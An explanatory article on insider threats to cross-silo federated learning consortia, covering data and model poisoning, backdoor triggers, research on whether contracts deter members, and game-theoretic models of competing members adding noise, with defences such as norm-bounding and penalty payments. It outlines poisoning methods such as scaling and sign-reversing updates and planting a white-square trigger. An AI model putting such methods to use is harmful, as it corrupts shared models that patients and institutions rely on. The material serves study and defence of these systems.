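# Insider threats in cross-silo federated learning consortia

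## Federated consortia and their insiders

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several parties, without pooling that data. Each party trains the model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for models that learn from data on mobile phones, such as those that predict the next word a person will type.

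Institutions have since taken up the method, mostly because law or commercial secrecy keeps them from sharing their data. *The future of digital health with federated learning* (Rieke, Hancox et al., 2020) lists several early groups. Four French hospitals worked together to predict how cancer patients respond to treatment, 30 healthcare institutions collaborated to outline tumours on scans, and ten drug companies joined to predict how chemical compounds bind to proteins.

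The standard definition, from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), describes federated learning as a setting in which several entities solve a machine-learning problem together under a central server, without moving their raw data. The paper calls federated learning between organisations "cross-silo", because each organisation's data sits in its own silo, and federated learning on phones "cross-device". In a cross-silo consortium, the members are the institutions that train the model, and the coordinator is the party that runs the server.

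Some designs let members combine their work among themselves without a coordinator, but these are rare in practice. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on cross-silo projects and found a single trusted coordinator in every deployment. The coordinator was usually the member that led the consortium, so the party that checks the others' work may also have its own data in the training.

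### One training round

Suppose that five hospitals want a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Training proceeds in rounds, and Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, divide a round into four steps:

1. The coordinator sends every hospital the current model. In the first round its parameters are random.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own X-rays. The training code compares the model's answers with the radiologists' labels and shifts the parameters a little to reduce the error, over and over.
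3. Each hospital subtracts the parameters it received from the parameters it now has. The difference is its update, which it sends to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator takes a weighted average of the five updates and adds it to the model. The result is the starting point of the next round.

Training ends when the model stops improving or when the hospitals reach a number of rounds that they fixed beforehand. For five hospitals the fourth step is:

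w_new = w + (n₁/n)·Δ₁ + (n₂/n)·Δ₂ + (n₃/n)·Δ₃ + (n₄/n)·Δ₄ + (n₅/n)·Δ₅

Here w stands for the parameters at the start of the round, Δ₁ for the first hospital's update, n₁ for the number of X-rays that hospital trained on, and n for the total across all five hospitals. McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as an average of the five retrained models, which is equivalent because the averaging weights add up to one.

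If the hospitals hold 4,000, 2,500, 1,500, 1,000 and 1,000 X-rays, their weights are 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10%. Suppose a parameter is at 0.50 and the hospitals' updates to it are +0.02, +0.04, +0.02, 0 and +0.03. The weighted average is +0.024, so the parameter moves to 0.524. The coordinator repeats this calculation for every parameter, and a real model has millions of them.

The weights depend on data sizes that the members report themselves, and the coordinator cannot count the X-rays because it never sees them. If the fifth hospital claims 6,000 instead of 1,000, the total rises to 15,000 and its weight goes from 10% to 40%. Huang and colleagues point out that the server needs to know the data sizes, and they mention auctions designed to make truthful reporting the better strategy. In practice, weights probably vary less than in this example, since Kuo and colleagues found that consortia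 tend to form among organisations of similar size. Five members of equal size would each have a weight of 20%.

A plain average also puts no limit on how far one update can move the result. If the fifth hospital sends −0.90 for the parameter above instead of +0.03, the average becomes −0.069 and the parameter falls to 0.431, although none of the other four hospitals' updates would lower it and the fifth has only a tenth of the weight. Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of outlying updates, but Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) reported in *Back to the Drawing Board* that working applications used only the plain average at the time. A coordinator could look for an odd update like this one, unless the consortium uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates.

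### Consortia and phones

Phones train by the same formula, but the participants differ. Avent and colleagues put the typical phone network at between a million and ten billion devices, from which the server picks 50 to 5,000 for each round. The server cannot select a specific phone, and a given phone will probably contribute to a given model only once. A consortium typically has between two and a hundred members. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) also gives a minimum of two, but puts the usual number at dozens or hundreds. The coordinator knows each member's identity, and most members take part in every round.

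A dishonest member benefits from the consortium's small size and from taking part in every round. It receives the new model after each round, so it can see what its last update achieved and adjust the next one. Avent and colleagues write that an attacker who controls one participant may not matter when the participants are phones but "could have enormous impact" in a consortium.

The same conditions make a member easier to hold to account. Everyone Kuo and colleagues interviewed said their projects ran under legal contracts, which set out the training procedure, what each member's data should look like, who may use the model, and the penalties for a breach. When federated learning runs across phones, the owners sign no comparable contract with each other. Much of the work of building a consortium goes into such arrangements. The members of a Nordic-Baltic health network of nine institutions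 in five countries wrote in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* that success depended far more on governance and trust than on algorithms.

The idea of a fixed group of known members fits pilot projects best. Fenoglio, Nieroda and colleagues (2026) note in *Admission Mechanisms for Scalable Federated Health Data Collaboration* that a pilot can run within a group its founders chose in advance, whereas a permanent service must handle organisations joining and leaving.

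### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning a model means corrupting it through its training. An attacker can do this by tampering with the training data or the model update.

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a member's training data but leaves the prescribed code unchanged. For example, someone at one of the five hospitals might change the label on 400 X-rays from "pneumonia" to "healthy". The code then trains on the false labels, and its update pushes the shared model towards missing pneumonia. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) studied this form of attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, where participants send ordinary-looking updates computed from mislabelled examples.

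In model poisoning, the attacker sends a manipulated update instead of the one the prescribed code would produce. An engineer at the fifth hospital writes a short script that takes the honest update, reverses its sign and multiplies it by 30, turning +0.03 into −0.90. The X-rays and their labels stay correct, so an auditor who inspected only the data would find nothing wrong.

Model poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning, because corrupted data can do harm only by changing the update, and a model poisoner can write any update. In 2019, Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is strictly more powerful, but knew of no proof. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (2023) cites studies that found it the more serious threat. However, a model poisoner needs control over what leaves the hospital's training machine, while a data poisoner needs only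 to reach the records.

Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, so the pneumonia model misses more cases and raises more false alarms for patients at all five hospitals. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs. For example, the model might classify X-rays as accurately as before, except that it reports healthy lungs whenever a small white square appears in the corner. A backdoor can also respond to a natural feature, such as the look of images from one make of scanner. Backdoors are hard to notice because the model's accuracy is normal when the hospitals test it on ordinary X-rays.

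An attacker can pursue either aim with either method. For example, an attacker who can only change the data can still plant the white-square backdoor by adding the square to some pneumonia images and labelling them healthy. Avent and colleagues describe a continuum between the two aims, since an attacker might ruin the model for everyone except one small group of patients, or choose a trigger so common that the backdoor activates on nearly every image.

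### Where a bad update comes from

When the shared model goes wrong because of one hospital's update, five quite different things may have happened there.

The hospital's management may have decided to cheat. Avent and colleagues observe that members of a consortium may also be business competitors, so a member could gain if its rivals end up with a worse model. It could also try to use the shared model while contributing little. *PoCQ* (2026) counts this "free-riding" among the attacks to expect where institutions compete. An institution that cheats already has the access it needs, because it controls the records, the training machine and the sample count it reports. It is also the party most directly bound by a contract, because it signed.

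An employee may act alone, out of a grudge, for a bribe, or to hide an earlier mistake. What they can attack depends on their job. An image labeller can poison the data, and an administrator of the training machine can poison the update. The consortium's contract binds the hospital, not the employee. The other members can make a claim against the hospital if the terms allow it, and the hospital can dismiss or sue the employee, but the threat of a penalty falls mainly on the hospital, which did not want the attack either. Security research sometimes excludes this case. For example, *PPFPL* (2025), which proposes a defence against data poisoning in consortia, leaves compromised employees out of its threat model and gives staff at the servers that combine and verify updates as an example.

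An intruder may have broken into the hospital's systems. The motive could be extortion, sabotage on behalf of a rival or a state, or planting a backdoor to exploit later. An intruder who reaches the training machine has the same powers as the hospital's own engineers, and the coordinator sees only an update from the right hospital with the right credentials. An intruder who reaches only the database can still poison data. *Pocket Diagnosis* (2020) assumes such an attack, in which an adversary inserts records into the training data of certain medical institutions that otherwise follow the protocol honestly. No contract binds the intruder, so the other members can at most hold the hospital to any security standards it promised.

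The term "insider" covers the management, the employee and the intruder, who all act through the hospital's legitimate role in the training.

Outsiders may have fed the hospital bad records without entering its systems. Hospitals take in information from patients, laboratories and referring clinics, and banks record whatever transactions their customers make. A fraud ring can run many harmless-looking payments through a bank so that the bank records the pattern as normal. This shapes the training data of any fraud model the bank helps to train. The ring's motive is clear, but it can influence only the records, so data poisoning is the only attack it can attempt. The ring has no agreement with the consortium, but the bank does and may be in breach if the contract required it to screen its data, even though it is also a victim.

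Participants can also cause harm by accident. Avent and colleagues give the example of a preprocessing fault that inverts the pixels of every image, which the server cannot detect directly because it never sees the images. Kuo and colleagues heard about more mundane problems, such as one organisation storing under "location" what another calls "address", and many companies still keeping their data in spreadsheets. One of their interviewees, who builds federated software, described tools for catching silent errors. Avent and colleagues judge such failures generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common. A contract can cover a hospital's accidental errors, since the hospital may have promised data of a certain quality. A penalty cannot deter a mistake that the hospital does not know it is making, though it might make the hospital check its data more carefully.

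The coordinator can find it hard to tell these cases apart. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that, for detection, a deliberate untargeted attack is no different from a system failure that corrupts an update. A good update can also look odd if a hospital treats unusual patients. Members' data do differ in practice. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, which covers 22,234 patients at six sites in five countries, reports that the benefit of joint training varied with site size and with how much the sites differed. A consortium that penalised every outlying update would punish some honest members.

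Members are reputable organisations under contract, and researchers have drawn very different assumptions from this. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) assumes that model poisoning is possible only when the clients are phones. *PPFPL* assumes from the members' reputations that fewer than half are malicious, which still allows for two in a consortium of five. Both are assumptions rather than findings about how institutions behave. Kuo and colleagues, who asked practitioners, conclude that contracts add no defence against an attack but give members a legal means of retaliation and enough trust to go ahead.

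Whether a known, accountable member is still a threat depends on how much damage one member can do, whether the others could prove who did it, and whether the risk of being caught and penalized would have deterred the person responsible.

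## The view that contracts make poisoning unlikely

The most optimistic view is that known, accountable members pose little threat. Rieke and colleagues took this view of medical consortia in 2020, when they divided federated collaborations into trusted and non-trusted types. In a trusted consortium, all parties are considered trustworthy and are bound by an enforceable collaboration agreement. They argue that such an agreement removes many motives for misconduct, including deliberate corruption of the model. The consortium therefore has less need of sophisticated countermeasures and can follow the ordinary rules of collaborative research. A non-trusted collaboration is too large for an enforceable agreement, and some participants may try to degrade the model. For these groups, Rieke and colleagues prescribe many protections, from encrypted submissions to defences against adversarial attacks.

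Rieke and colleagues claim only that an agreement removes many motives and reduces the need for countermeasures. They also want every medical consortium, trusted or not, to keep records of data access and training settings. Their claim is partly true by definition, because a consortium counts as trusted only if its members are trustworthy. It is also an opinion, since the article gives the consensus view of 17 authors from universities, research institutes and companies such as NVIDIA and Owkin, and contains no measurement of how often members misbehave.

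### Why a member would hold back

Shejwalkar and colleagues give the reasons that Rieke and colleagues leave out. Model poisoning works by adjusting the update round after round, so an outsider has to break into a bank or a hospital, where professionals maintain the software, and then keep that access. Members could instead poison the model themselves, but that would take a strong incentive, such as money, and either several parties willing to breach the contract together or one party willing to hack and risk criminal liability. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that model poisoning is not a practical threat to a consortium.

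The argument is stronger than its proponents claim. A member that poisons the shared model damages something it meant to use. Cheating is also harder for an institution than for a lone person, because different people may have to write and run the script, a manager has to approve it or ignore it, and any of them may tell others later.

An intruder with access to a bank usually has better uses for it than poisoning the shared model. Shejwalkar and colleagues make a similar point about federated learning on phones: a team skilled enough to run a large poisoning campaign could steal login details, commit bank fraud or deploy ransomware instead. The argument is stronger for someone who already has access to a bank's systems.

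Some attack research partly supports this view. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) presents an attack that relies on injecting fake participants into training. It acknowledges that this attack and earlier ones are harder to carry out in a consortium, where the participants are a few verified institutions, and leaves a realistic account of the threat there to future work.

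Defences can also reduce accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 participants whose data differed. Plain averaging gave 86.6% accuracy, while the robust rules Bulyan and Krum gave 81.1% and 46.9%. A consortium that expects no attack has good reason to avoid such losses. However, norm-bounding, which shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit, also reached 86.6% and needs about as much computation as plain averaging. The loss of accuracy is therefore an argument against elaborate defences, but hardly against simple ones.

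### The experiment with 50 silos

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested one part of their case by asking what happens when members are honest but some of their customers or patients supply false data.

The researchers simulated 50 silos, all of which took part in every round. Each silo represented an organisation such as a bank, had the same number of users, and trained on all the data they contributed. Real organisations might filter out bad records, but the researchers omitted this step to give the attacker the best conditions. A small share of the users were malicious, and the researchers either spread them evenly over the silos or concentrated them in a few. The coordinator used the plain average, which has no defence against poisoning.

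Their data poisoning attacks flip labels in one of two ways. The static version replaces each class with a fixed counterpart, so in a ten-class task the first class becomes the last. In the dynamic version, the attacker first trains a stand-in for the shared model, then gives each example the label to which the stand-in assigns the lowest probability. Neither version was more effective on every dataset, so they tried both.

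They also assumed that a malicious user could plausibly supply at most 100 times as much data as the average honest user, because a silo can inspect what its users send and would notice an extremely large contribution. If one user in a thousand were malicious and each malicious user supplied this generous maximum, false records would make up about 9% of all the data.

The study used three datasets: FEMNIST, with 671,585 handwritten characters in 62 classes; CIFAR10, with 60,000 photographs; and Purchase, with 197,324 records in 100 classes. The researchers plotted the cross-silo results for each dataset and described the accuracy loss as negligible. They called data poisoning "completely ineffective" against consortia, even with plain averaging.

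Dilution probably explains most of this. A bank computes its update from all its customers' records, so a few false ones barely change it. The attacks were also weak in the paper's phone experiments, where accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on Purchase when 0.1% of phones poisoned their data.

The result is good evidence that outsiders are unlikely to feed honest members enough bad records to lower the model's general accuracy. But real outsiders may have a narrower goal. A fraud ring, for example, only needs a model that passes its own payments, and the model can still catch other fraud. Shejwalkar and colleagues write in their appendix that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even in systems with state-of-the-art defences, although the same technique does not lower general accuracy even in a system with no defences. Their experiment therefore covers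 the goal that data poisoning is least effective at achieving.

It also leaves out poisoned examples that carry correct labels. An attacker can alter an image slightly and label it correctly, so a radiologist who checks the labels sees nothing wrong. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that this would be the attack to study if silos inspected their data, but leave it to later work.

### What the experiment did not measure

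In the experiment, every silo honestly ran the prescribed code on the data it had collected and reported the result. The paper addresses model poisoning in a consortium only by arguing about how likely it is, and its own analysis shows how much depends on that argument.

When the server takes a plain average of the updates, a single harmful update multiplied by a huge number, such as 10^20, is enough to ruin the model. In the paper's phone experiments, model poisoning did far more damage than data poisoning, even with far fewer attackers. On the Purchase dataset, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.4% when 0.01% of phones sent manipulated updates, but by only 0.1 percentage points when ten times as many phones used false data.

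In many rounds the server selects no attacker's phone, which limits the damage. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness they found to this sampling. A consortium lacks this protection because every member takes part in every round. The paper gives no evidence that a consortium's model would withstand a manipulated update from a member if the coordinator uses a plain average.

A coordinator would probably reject an update that large, as defenders of the view might argue, provided that someone inspects the individual updates or limits their length. Either step is a countermeasure that the consortium has to decide to adopt, even if it takes little effort. Many software platforms leave that decision to the consortium. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 platforms from industry and universities, only three of which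 come with a robust aggregation rule.

Chen and colleagues find that idealised tests often overstate the risk of poisoning, and that under practical conditions several attacks lose their effect or visibly harm ordinary accuracy. But they study phones and similar devices, and their main objection to earlier work is that it lets attackers take part whenever they like. That is unrealistic for phones. If a server picks a tenth of the devices at random each round, a given device has a 0.001% chance of taking part in five particular rounds in a row. Institutions, however, can normally take part in every round, so for a hospital in a consortium of five the chance is close to 100%.

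The argument about motives also has a gap. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe several parties colluding or one party hacking, but a member can send a false update from its own machine without doing either. They do consider an insider when they discuss phones, writing that an attacker who controls more than a tenth of the participants is more plausibly someone inside the company that makes the app. They set that case aside because such a person could probably control the server too. But in a consortium of five, each member makes up a fifth of the participants, whether or not it controls the server.

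Later papers have repeated the conclusion without its limits. In their 2022 survey, Huang and colleagues call security a less serious issue in consortia because organisations are harder to compromise, and they cite the experiments as showing that poisoning attacks have a minor impact there. The experiments showed this only for false data from users. Shejwalkar and colleagues had called model poisoning by members practically unlikely, but three years later *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* ruled it out from the start as a condition of its test. Some recent work does measure the threat. *XFED* (2026) tests model poisoning in a simulated consortium with 1% to 30% malicious members and finds that its own attack does more harm as their share rises.

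### Five members instead of fifty

Many consortia have far fewer than the 50 silos that Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated. Most of their findings about users probably hold for these smaller groups, but almost none of their claims about percentages of attackers do.

If false records from users make up 1% of the total and one member holds them all, the number of members changes both the share of that member's records that are false and its weight in the average. With 50 equal members, half of its records are false and its weight is 2%. With five, 5% of its records are false and its weight is 20%. The product is 1% in both cases. The effect on training is not exactly proportional to this product, and five members may differ from 50 in ways that only an experiment would reveal. But the dilution that protected the 50 silos should also protect five, as long as false records remain a small share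 of the total.

A corrupt member changes that share. If an employee or an intruder falsifies all the records at one of 50 equal members, 2% of the consortium's data is false. If there are only five equal members, the share is 20%. To reach 20% in the original experiment, the researchers would have had to poison ten whole silos. The limit on false data also disappears, because it relies on an honest silo inspecting what its users send. Nobody inspects what a dishonest silo sends, and the silo reports its own sample count.

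The percentages that the paper calls practical cannot describe the members of a small consortium. The paper allows at most 0.1% of participants to poison data and at most 0.01% to manipulate updates, and it calls the 20% to 50% common in earlier research unrealistic. Those limits make sense for a billion phones, but one dishonest member in a consortium of five is already 20%. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* sets a ceiling of 5% for data poisoning, which a single dishonest member would exceed in any consortium with fewer than 20 members.

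Norm-bounding also protects a small consortium less than a large one. Suppose all honest updates have the same length and direction, and norm-bounding limits a dishonest member to an update of that length. The member does the most harm in that round by sending the exact opposite of an honest update. With 50 members, the average update is then (49 − 1)/50, or 96%, of what it would have been, and training barely slows. With five members, it is (4 − 1)/5, or 60%.

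| One dishonest member, equal data sizes | 50 members | 5 members |
|---|---|---|
| Its weight in the plain average | 2% | 20% |
| False data if it corrupts all its records | 2% | 20% |
| Progress lost in a round to one opposing update of normal length | 4% | 40% |

The honest members in this example still outweigh the attacker in every round, so norm-bounding prevents the collapse that a plain average allows. Norm-bounding made the effect of an attack negligible for phones, but one member's effect here is not negligible. Some other defences stop working altogether. Multi-Krum, which performed well in the phone experiments, averages a selected set of updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues state that the number selected, c, must satisfy n − c > 2m + 2, where n is the number of participants and m the number of attackers. With five participants and one attacker, c must be less than one, so there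 is nothing to average.

### Break-ins and staff

The argument that model poisoning is unlikely therefore depends on how often someone gains control of a member's training machine and keeps it long enough to poison the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that banks and hospitals suffer large data breaches. They argue that these breaches are short-lived and let intruders steal information but not change the infrastructure.

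Neither half of that answer holds in general. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files, so an attacker who deploys it has changed the systems and not just copied from them. How long an intruder needs depends on the goal. Lowering the model's accuracy gradually without being noticed requires access over many rounds. An intruder can ruin a plain average in one round, although the coordinator would probably notice and restore an earlier copy of the model. An intruder who waits for the last round also needs little time, and there are no later honest rounds to dilute the change. Falsifying records takes even less time, because a member's own code keeps training on the false records after the intruder has left.

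The difficulty of gaining access is a better objection than duration. Someone who breaks into a hospital's email or billing system has not reached the machine that trains the model, and may not know that it exists. Poisoning is rarer still because most intruders would also have to want this particular target, understand the training code and write an update that passes any checks the coordinator applies.

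But the consortium faces this risk once for every member. Suppose, for illustration, that each institution had an independent 2% chance per year of an intrusion that reached its training machine. The chance that at least one member was compromised in a year would be about 10% for a consortium of five and 64% for one of 50. A larger consortium therefore gives intruders more ways in, although each compromised member has less influence.

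Shejwalkar and colleagues give no rate, and breach statistics would be a poor substitute. A count of stolen patient records does not show how many intruders could have altered those records or the software that processes them. A useful figure would give the share of hospitals or banks in which an unauthorised person could change training data or code, and for how long. Without such a figure, "practically unlikely" is an expert judgement rather than a measurement, though it may be sound for any single institution.

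The argument is weakest when applied to staff. Professional maintenance keeps strangers out, but the people who do it already have access. An engineer with a grudge does not need to break in or get another institution's help, and can stay for years. Cheating is difficult for an institution to organize, but one person can write and run a short script without telling anyone. The risk of dismissal and prosecution will still deter many people. To estimate the insider risk, the consortium would need to know how often staff at its members tamper with records or systems, which figures on outside attacks do not measure.

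### What silence about incidents would show

A practitioner might argue more simply that consortia have run for years with no known poisoned models. Neither Rieke and colleagues nor Shejwalkar and colleagues argue from a record of incidents. A clean record would be some evidence that poisoning is unlikely, but how much depends on whether a consortium would discover that its model had been poisoned.

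Shejwalkar and colleagues chose to study untargeted attacks partly because a small loss of accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time. Their example is a model that would have reached 85% accuracy without an attack and reaches between 78% and 82% with one. The organisation that runs it has no reliable benchmark for its own task, so it assumes that the lower figure is the best achievable. A hospital in a consortium can compare the joint model with one trained on its own records, but if the joint model is still better, the hospital has little reason to suspect that it should have been better still, and even less reason to suspect a backdoor.

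A suspicion is also hard to investigate when nobody outside a hospital can see its records, as *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) points out and Rieke and colleagues acknowledge. A consortium may blame a disappointing model on differences between the hospitals' patients, which are usually the real cause. If it finds a culprit, it may prefer to settle privately.

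A lack of reported poisonings is weaker evidence that poisoning is rare if many cases go unreported. Suppose that 100 consortium projects have finished and nobody has reported a poisoning. If every poisoning were reported, the lack of reports would be strong evidence that fewer than about 3% of projects suffer one, because a higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one report. If only one poisoning in ten were reported, the same lack of reports would be compatible with a rate of up to about 30%.

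The lack of reported attacks is therefore decent evidence against crude attacks, which ruin a model in ways its users would notice. It is weak evidence against the small losses of accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues worried about, and weaker still against backdoors.

Their two arguments are also in tension. They take untargeted attacks seriously because the victim may never notice, but they dismiss model poisoning by members because a member would risk breach of contract or prosecution. A member that expects the poisoning to go unnoticed has less reason to fear those consequences.

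## The view that competing members will cheat

Members that sell to the same customers want an advantage over each other as well as a good shared model. The optimistic view assumes they want only the shared model. A lender that predicts defaults more accurately than its rivals can offer better rates. Joint training improves every lender's predictions, so it gives none of them an advantage. A lender would gain one if it could spoil the others' models while keeping its own accurate.

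In *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues (2023) modelled this conflict as a game between rational players. They found that players distort their contributions so heavily that joint training becomes useless, unless the consortium changes the rules. This is a theorem about idealised players, not an observation of real firms, so how well it applies depends on how closely real members resemble those players.

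### The game

Suppose that five lenders want to know the average loss on a certain kind of loan. Each computes an average from its own records and sends it to the coordinator, who averages the five figures and returns the result. This is much simpler than training a neural network, but it has the same structure of private data, one message per member and a plain average. Dorner and colleagues solve it for any number of members, N, who all hold the same number of records. Each member tries to maximise this reward:

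reward = (average squared error of the other members) − λ × (own squared error)

A member's error is the distance between its final estimate and the truth. The positive number λ measures how much the member cares about its own accuracy compared with its rivals' errors. At λ = 10, a member loses as much from one unit of its own squared error as it gains from ten units of its rivals' average squared error.

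Members may add random noise to their message, shift it in a chosen direction, or both, and may decide how much after looking at their own records. The only restriction is that they cannot use any knowledge of the truth beyond what their records contain.

When the result comes back, each member removes its own manipulation, which it can do exactly because it knows what it added and that its message had a weight of 1/N. It then defends itself against the other members' manipulation by mixing the result with its own figure, in whatever proportion it chooses.

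### A worked example

Suppose a lender that relies only on its own records has a squared error of 1. If all five lenders are honest, the average of their figures has a squared error of 1/5, or 0.2.

One lender adds noise of size a, with mean square a². The noise has a weight of 1/N in the result, so it adds a²/N² to the squared error. With a = 5 and five members, the increase is 1. If the four rivals trust the result, their squared error rises from 0.2 to 1.2, which is worse than if they had never joined. The cheat subtracts its own noise, so its squared error stays at 0.2.

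With 50 members, the same noise adds 25/2,500 = 0.01. The rivals' squared error rises from 0.02 to 0.03.

In this game the cheat can clean its own copy of the model, so its own error does not change. Its reward in the group of five therefore rises by 1 whatever the value of λ. Even a lender that cared a thousand times more about its own accuracy than about its rivals' would gain by cheating. The objection that a poisoner damages a model it meant to use fails here, but only because the poisoner can clean its copy.

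Rivals can limit the damage if they know how much noise to expect. In the group of five, they do best by giving their own figure 56% of the weight, which cuts their squared error from 1.2 to 0.64, still more than three times the level under honest reporting.

Even noise of size 5 can look innocent because, as Dorner and colleagues point out, adding noise can have the same effect as hiding a random part of one's data. If the lenders' figures differ only by chance, a lender that computes its average from half its records adds noise of size 1, and one that uses a twenty-sixth of them adds noise of size 5. The second lender could run exactly the prescribed code on about 4% of its records and claim to have used them all.

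### What happens when everyone cheats

The usual way to predict the outcome of such a game is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Dorner and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium in which everyone's manipulation stays finite. If the noise is finite, rivals do better by giving the shared result some weight, and as long as they do, a member can always gain by adding more noise.

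The proof assumes that members can send anything, that they play once, and that the coordinator averages whatever arrives and punishes nobody. A real member would hesitate to send a figure far outside the plausible range, so an appendix considers the case where noise is capped. If members can add noise but can't shift their figures in a chosen direction, the only equilibrium is for everyone to add as much noise as the cap allows and rely partly on their own data.

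In the example, a group of N members keeps N/(N + A²) of the benefit of collaboration, where A is the limit. At a limit of 5, a group of 50 keeps two thirds and a group of five keeps one sixth. Each of the five lenders ends with a squared error of 0.87 instead of 0.2, but none can do better by being honest alone. Those with λ above 1 would all prefer the outcome in which everyone is honest. With a limit of 1, the group of five would keep five sixths, so even a small group can tolerate mild cheating.

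Dorner and colleagues note that under a fixed limit, members' error shrinks as the group grows, at the same rate as under honesty. That is reassuring for a large consortium, but a small one has fewer honest messages to dilute a false one. Its members may also make up most of their market, so a member that spoils four models can harm all of its competitors.

### Making honesty pay

Dorner and colleagues propose two changes to the rules. In the first, each member pays a penalty of C times the squared distance between its message and the average message, and the coordinator divides the penalty equally among the other members. The net payments add up to zero, and if everyone is honest, each member's expected net payment is also zero.

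Honesty is then an equilibrium if C exceeds 1/((N − 1)² − 1). This threshold is 1/15 for five members and 1/2,400 for 50, so the smaller group needs a rate 160 times higher. With five members and C = 0.1, the lender that adds noise of size 5 still gains 1 from its rivals' errors but pays 1.5 on average.

A lender would also pay 1.5 if its honest figure differed from the others' by 5 because its clientele was unusual. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that members with unusual data may stay away for this reason, even though a model often needs such data most. They advise keeping C low and using the scheme only among firms whose data plausibly come from a common source.

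Collusion is a further weakness. Dorner and colleagues expect small coalitions to fail but do not prove it, and they warn that a coalition large enough to move the average reduces its own penalties. In a consortium of five, two members are enough. If two lenders shift their figures by 5 in the same direction and tell each other, the squared error of the three honest lenders rises by 4, which raises each conspirator's reward by 3. At C = 0.1, each conspirator's penalty is only about 0.4.

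The payments also require members to put a monetary value on accuracy and on a rival's loss of it. For consortia that cannot do this, the second proposal uses noise instead of payments. The coordinator adds noise to the result it sends each member, and it adds more the further that member's message lies from the average.

The scheme increases honest members' error even when nobody cheats, because their messages also differ. In the group of five, their squared error would be 0.27 at C = 0.1 and 0.6 at C = 1, compared with 0.2 without the scheme.

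A cheating member can also escape by ignoring the answer and relying on its own records. Dorner and colleagues missed this in the first version of their paper and found the gap when they used a language model to help translate their results into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The corrected theorem holds only if members limit the weight they give their own records. For five lenders with λ = 1, the limit is about 25% at C = 0.1 and 82% at C = 1. A higher C therefore closes more of the loophole but reduces accuracy more for honest members. A member who joined only to do damage would not care about the answer.

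### From averages to neural networks

Dorner and colleagues apply the payments to every update when training runs over many rounds. They prove that high enough payments keep the noise members add as close to zero as the consortium likes. The proof assumes that members add only undirected noise and fix its size in advance. It also assumes a bowl-shaped loss function with a single lowest point, which neural networks do not have, so the researchers tested the payments in simulations on two neural networks.

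One model learned to recognise handwritten characters from FEMNIST, and the other learned to classify the sentiment of Twitter posts. Each person who wrote the characters or posts was treated as a participant, and the server picked three participants at random in each of 10,650 steps. A third of the participants cheated by adding noise to their updates. The researchers counted any rise in the final model's loss, a measure of its error, as the cheats' gain, and assumed the cheats had no interest in their own accuracy.

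With honest participants, the models reached 86% accuracy on FEMNIST and 68% on Twitter. Noise of size 9 raised the loss on FEMNIST by 0.042, and noise of size 5 raised it on Twitter by 0.079. Without payments, cheats gained from adding noise. On FEMNIST, a penalty rate of 0.00005 was enough to make noise of size 9 unprofitable. Even at four times that rate, 90% of honest participants paid less than 0.006 in total. Twitter required higher rates, and at the highest rate tested, 90% of honest participants paid less than 0.034 in total.

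Dorner and colleagues also replaced the average with the median, which is more robust. The median reduced the effect of a given amount of noise, but cheating members could do as much damage as before by adding more noise.

These experiments show that the payments can outweigh the gain from adding noise when the model is a neural network, a case the proof does not cover. They do not represent a small consortium well, because each of FEMNIST's 3,597 writers took part in about nine steps, whereas a bank in a consortium would take part in all of them. The researchers also set the amount of noise themselves, so the results cannot show whether a firm would choose to add any.

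The advantage from cheating carries over to neural networks in at least one setting. *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) simulated participants who exchange models directly, without a server. When 30% of them were selfish, their CIFAR10 models were at least 11% more accurate than the other participants' models. But participants in this setting can send false models to their rivals. In a consortium with a coordinator, a cheating member receives the same damaged model as everyone else and has to repair its own copy to gain an advantage.

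### Holding back instead of poisoning

A firm that does not want to help its rivals has less drastic options than poisoning, such as refusing to join or joining and contributing little.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, studied the decision to join with a standard economic model of firms whose costs fall as their data grow. Firms gain more from sharing when their products differ and when the learning task is hard, because extra data then bring a larger improvement. If two firms sell similar products and the task is easy, a firm with 60% of the combined data can gain from pooling it, while a firm with 80% loses. When firms can choose to share only part of their data, the model predicts that a much larger firm would share almost none of it with a small rival.

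The firms with the most to lose from stronger rivals have a good reason not to join a consortium, so those that do join probably expect to gain from an honest result. This weakens the case that competing members will cheat, though it doesn't apply to a firm that joins in order to cheat.

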